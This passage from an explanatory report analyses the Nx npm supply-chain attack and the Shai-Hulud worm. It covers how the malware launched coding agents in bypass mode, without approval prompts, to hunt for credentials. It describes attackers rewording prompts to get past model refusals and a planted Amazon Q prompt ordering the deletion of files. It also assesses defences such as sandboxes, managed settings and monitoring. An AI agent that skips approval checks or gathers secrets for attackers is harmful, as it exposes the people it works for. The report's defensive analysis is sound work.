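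Analysts disagree about which package was infected first. ReversingLabs names `rxnt-authentication`, published at 17:58 UTC on 14 September, as the earliest known infected package. Kaspersky names `ngx-bootstrap`, because its first malicious version ran the script before installation, while all the others ran it afterwards. Kaspersky infers from this that the attackers prepared that version themselves. If the attackers planted the worm in several packages, as Wiz's account implies, there may be no single starting point.

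The similarities in method are weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack* calls them "too many to ignore". Both attacks put stolen data in victims' own GitHub accounts, exposed private repositories and targeted macOS and Linux. But anyone who had downloaded the packages had a copy of the Nx malware, and security companies had described it in detail, so another group could easily have copied it.

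It is also unclear whether the same people carried out both attacks. Datadog Security Labs reports a belief that they did, but Help Net Security describes the worm's operators as unknown. The use of stolen Nx credentials wouldn't show that the attackers were the same, because the leaked files were public for hours and anyone could have taken them. Google Cloud already distinguishes UNC6426 from the "unknown threat group" that attacked Nx. But UNC6426 renamed its victim's repositories in the style of the second phase, so it may have carried out some or all of that phase, or imitated it.

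GitHub could probably determine how the worm started, since it runs npm and should be able to see which tokens published the first infected versions. It has written only that the worm got in through compromised maintainer accounts. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can save stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later. The worm appeared 19 days after the Nx attack, which fits that pattern, but GitHub doesn't connect the two. On the available evidence, the worm probably started with credentials stolen in the Nx attack, and its operators remain unidentified.

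### Later waves

A second worm, Shai-Hulud 2.0, appeared in November 2025 and infected 796 packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). Unit 42 found that if the worm couldn't steal credentials or send them out, it tried to destroy the user's home directory. Akamai notes that the May 2026 wave, which struck TanStack and led to the Nx Console compromise, was the first that didn't begin with a stolen credential.

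Later versions targeted AI tools more. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* reports that the May version collected more of these tools' secrets and could also spread through code editor settings, without anyone installing an npm package. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) describes another variant that, by August, was searching 469 locations for credentials, up from 189. The locations included AI tools' configuration files, where developers increasingly keep access keys. Microsoft has also analysed ChainDrop, a self-spreading npm malware that adds configuration files for Claude and VS Code to victims' repositories to infect other developers who work on them.

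The name Shai-Hulud no longer points to a single group. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, reports that the source code of the third version appeared online in May 2026. TeamPCP, a cybercrime group that had used the worm, then offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest attack with it. In September, an already documented version turned up in four new npm releases, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*

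Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP in August 2026. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, dates the start of the group's supply-chain attacks to March 2026, and Krebs says the group emerged in late 2025. Neither connects the two men to the Nx theft.

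## What the attack showed about AI coding agents

AI coding agents normally ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. The Nx malware turned off these permission checks with a single option when it started Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q. It also ran the agents non-interactively, so they carried out one task and exited without opening a session the victim might notice.

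### Why developers bypass approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that developers can't start a large task and walk away when every file change and shell command needs approval. Bypass mode solves this, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in it. When users do see prompts, they approve 97% of them.

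Most of those approvals are probably for harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one approval prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate was about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for an alternative to prompts. But a rate this low suggests that prompts are weak protection even against the dangers they are meant to stop.

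### Why prompts could not stop the malware

Approval prompts protect the user from an agent that makes a mistake or follows hostile instructions in something it reads. They are designed for agents that the user starts. In the Nx attack, the install script started the agent from the user's own account, so the script could choose any option the user could, including a bypass mode that skips the prompts, even if the victim had never used one. Snyk advises developers not to run agents in these modes, which is sensible but would not have helped here.

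The agent gave the malware no new access. The install script could already read every file the user could, and the script itself opened the files that the agent listed. Without bypass modes, the attackers would probably have lost the agent's file search but still stolen the GitHub and npm tokens.

Wiz found that some launches of Claude Code failed because the bypass option needed approval. That requirement may not stop the same attack today. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code shows a warning the first time someone starts an interactive session in bypass mode, but not in non-interactive runs.

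### How well the AI search worked

Wiz measured the search in its sample of the leaked data. The attackers lost victims at every stage:

| Stage | What Wiz found |
|---|---|
| The victim had an agent | Roughly half had at least one of the three, most often Claude Code |
| The agent accepted the request | Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, Amazon Q behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often |
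| The agent could search widely | Default workspace limits stopped almost a quarter of Gemini interactions |
| The search produced files to upload | Under a quarter of cases, with over 20,000 files from 225 users |
| The files contained working secrets | Under 100 different secrets |

These shares have different denominators, so multiplying them would be misleading. The "under a quarter" figure appears to cover all cases, including victims with no agent. Among victims who had an agent, the search may have produced files nearly half the time.

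Many of those files were worthless. Agents often searched only Nx's own folder and listed the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Other agents never ran the search because the account had run out of credit or the login didn't work.

Wiz counted over 2,000 leaked secrets in the first phase of the attack, so the AI search found fewer than one in twenty of them. Most of the secrets it found were keys for AI services and cloud platforms, whose theft can still be damaging. The first releases also targeted cryptocurrency wallets, but Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data.

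### Model refusals

The attackers reworded their request between releases, which all came out within about two hours. Wiz identified at least three versions, and Okta reports at least four, citing an interview with the security researcher Paul McCarty. One rewording, apparently meant to make the search seem legitimate, led to refusals. The last releases used different wording.

Refusals reduced the damage, but they are not a dependable defence. Claude accepted the request about three times out of four, and the same request can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The request was also hard to judge because it resembled an ordinary file search. Attackers can test different wordings on their own machines before releasing anything.

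Okta calls the agents "reliable enough at scale" for attackers. Wiz's figures cast doubt on that for this attack, but they are for the models of August 2025. Newer models may search better, and may refuse more or less often.

### Whether the attack was new

Kurmi calls the attack the "first known case" of attackers turning developers' AI assistants into tools for a supply-chain attack, but elsewhere in the same article calls it only "one of the first" and mentions an earlier attack on Amazon Q.

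Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* describes that attack, which became public on 23 July 2025, a month before the Nx releases. Someone had abused GitHub Actions to get into the repository of Amazon Q's VS Code extension and added a prompt telling the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The command for starting the agent contained a mistake, and Amazon reported that it did not run successfully in any customer's environment. Wiz recorded Amazon Q's responses to the Nx malware's command, so that command did work.

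Wiz also describes LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team reported on 17 July. LameHug prompted a language model hosted by Hugging Face to write commands for collecting system information and documents, then ran them on the victim's machine. It had its own access to a model, whereas the Nx malware used agents that the victims had installed and paid for.

Kurmi's stronger claim holds only if the failed Amazon Q attack doesn't count. The Nx attack seems to be the first known case in which malware got coding agents to work for the attackers on many people's machines. Snyk's "likely one of the first" is a safer description.

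### Why the attackers used AI

An agent can adapt its search to an unfamiliar machine more easily than fixed code can. Okta thinks this was the main reason agents were useful to the attackers. But the first version of the attackers' prompt already listed the folders and filenames to look for, so a short conventional program could have done much the same search.

The attackers may also have used agents to evade detection. Security tools often look for known malicious code, and a request in plain English may not match any of it. The agent may also run different commands each time, and security software may be less likely to flag it than an unknown program. Researchers who ran the malware on a test machine without an agent would not have seen this part of it work.

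Wiz's article considers these explanations but concludes that the attackers probably used AI for its novelty. It argues that the attackers would have done better to generate the search code in advance, test it and include it in the package. This would have avoided refusals and left no records with AI companies, which could also have blocked the requests.

The results support Wiz's criticism. Ordinary code stole the GitHub tokens that made the later phases possible, while the AI search added little. The results don't settle the motive, though, because the attackers may have expected the search to work better than it did.

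### Administrator settings

Organisations can set a rule that disables bypass mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation says the rule can go in any settings file, but recommends managed settings, which an administrator controls and users can't override. Malware running as the user could remove the rule from the user's own settings. A managed rule would have blocked the command that the Nx malware used to run Claude Code.

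Malware using a modified command could probably still get a list of files without bypass mode. In every mode, Claude Code runs certain read-only commands without approval, including common file-search tools, and by default these can search outside the project folder. Administrators can block reads outside the project with a separate setting.

Neither setting restricts the install script itself. It would still have collected the victim's tokens and environment variables.

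### Sandboxes and who controls them

A sandbox that an agent applies to itself offers little protection if malware starts the agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses the operating system to limit shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is off by default, and whoever starts a session can change its settings.

Even with the sandbox on, the defaults would not have protected the files that the Nx malware wanted:

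- Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files.
- Claude's own file-reading and file-writing tools run outside the sandbox.
- In bypass mode, Claude can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox without asking.

Administrators can use managed settings to require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and forbid retries outside it. They also need to specify which credentials to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list.

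For a wider boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container or similar sandbox. This also limits Claude's file tools. But if the developer installs Nx outside the container, the malicious script runs outside it too.

The boundary therefore has to include package installation. Google Cloud recommends using sandboxing tools or package managers that block install scripts. Installing packages in a container that held the project but no valuable credentials would have prevented most of the theft. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's point that attackers can't steal credentials from a sandbox that never contained them.

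An agent's sandbox can help when the agent itself installs the package, because its limits also apply to any program a sandboxed command starts. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation lists malicious npm packages among the risks that sandboxing reduces. The sandbox would have stopped the Nx script from changing the user's terminal start-up files. It would also have blocked the upload unless the user had allowed access to GitHub's servers, as many developers might.

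### Workspace limits and trust prompts

Workspace limits confine an agent to the current project. Of these defences, only workspace limits had a measured effect on the attack. They stopped almost a quarter of Gemini interactions, even though the malware had turned off approval prompts. Like a sandbox that the agent applies to itself, they are weaker if the program that starts the agent can choose a different workspace.

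A workspace trust prompt asks users whether they trust a folder before a tool loads the folder's settings or runs its code. It would probably have done little against the Nx malware, which was already running and didn't need the victim to open a hostile folder. Trust prompts are more useful against malware such as ChainDrop, which spreads through configuration files in repositories.

### Keeping secrets out of files

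Google Cloud recommends storing tokens in an encrypted password manager or the operating system's keychain, so that an AI-assisted search can't find them in ordinary files. In the Nx attack, this would have removed much of what the agents were searching for. It would also have protected npm tokens from the install script, which read them from a configuration file.

Keeping credentials in secure storage might not have protected the GitHub token, because GitHub's command-line tool can also output tokens stored there. Developers would also have had to keep keys out of environment variables.

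### Monitoring agents

Google Cloud also advises organisations to watch AI agents as closely as they watch administrative command-line tools, particularly for unusual searches, such as an agent compiling a list of sensitive files. Monitoring might not have stopped the Nx malware in time, but it could have alerted employers to infections that many of them learned of only from Wiz.

The bypass option alone would be a poor warning sign, because a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions use it. An npm install script that starts an agent is much more suspicious. Kurmi ran a malicious Nx release under StepSecurity's own monitoring product, which flagged the release's calls to GitHub as abnormal and recorded the script's request for the GitHub token.

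Snyk suggests checking the shell history for bypass options. That would probably miss this attack, because the history normally records the commands a user types, not those a script starts. Semgrep suggested checking saved session histories, which are a better place to look.

### Claude Code's defaults in late 2026

Since the attack, Anthropic has added a sandbox and an automated alternative to approval prompts, but has kept bypass mode.

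| Date | Change or current state |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic introduces the optional sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts* |
| March 2026 | Auto mode begins as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| October 2026 | The sandbox is still off by default |
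| November 2026 | Auto mode is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on all plans, and bypass mode is still available |

In auto mode, a second model reviews riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. In Anthropic's test, this model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the human testers. Anthropic attributes the change to prompt fatigue and demand for longer unattended work, and its August announcement doesn't mention Nx.

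Auto mode addresses a different problem from the one in the Nx attack. It blocks Claude from starting another agent in bypass mode, but it can't review the launch when an install script starts an agent outside the session. It also lets Claude install packages that a project already lists as dependencies. If one of those packages were malicious, the reviewing model would see the installation command, but not necessarily what the install script did.

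Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code by default denies actions that need approval in non-interactive runs, unless the user has arranged for that approval in advance. This default applies only when nobody specifies a permission mode, so it would not have applied to the Nx malware, which specified bypass mode.

Auto mode could still help indirectly. If it persuades developers to stop using bypass mode, malware that uses it will be easier to spot.

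### How later reports use the case

Later accounts often treat the attack as an example of "living off the land", in which attackers use tools already on a victim's machine. Okta calls it a turning point in attackers' use of AI. Google Cloud, which calls the malware QUIETVAULT, draws partly on this case for its advice about monitoring agents.

The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, lists the attack as Incident 1210. Its *Report 6218* (2025) reprints Snyk's article, including the "likely one of the first" claim, so it adds no independent evidence that the attack was new.
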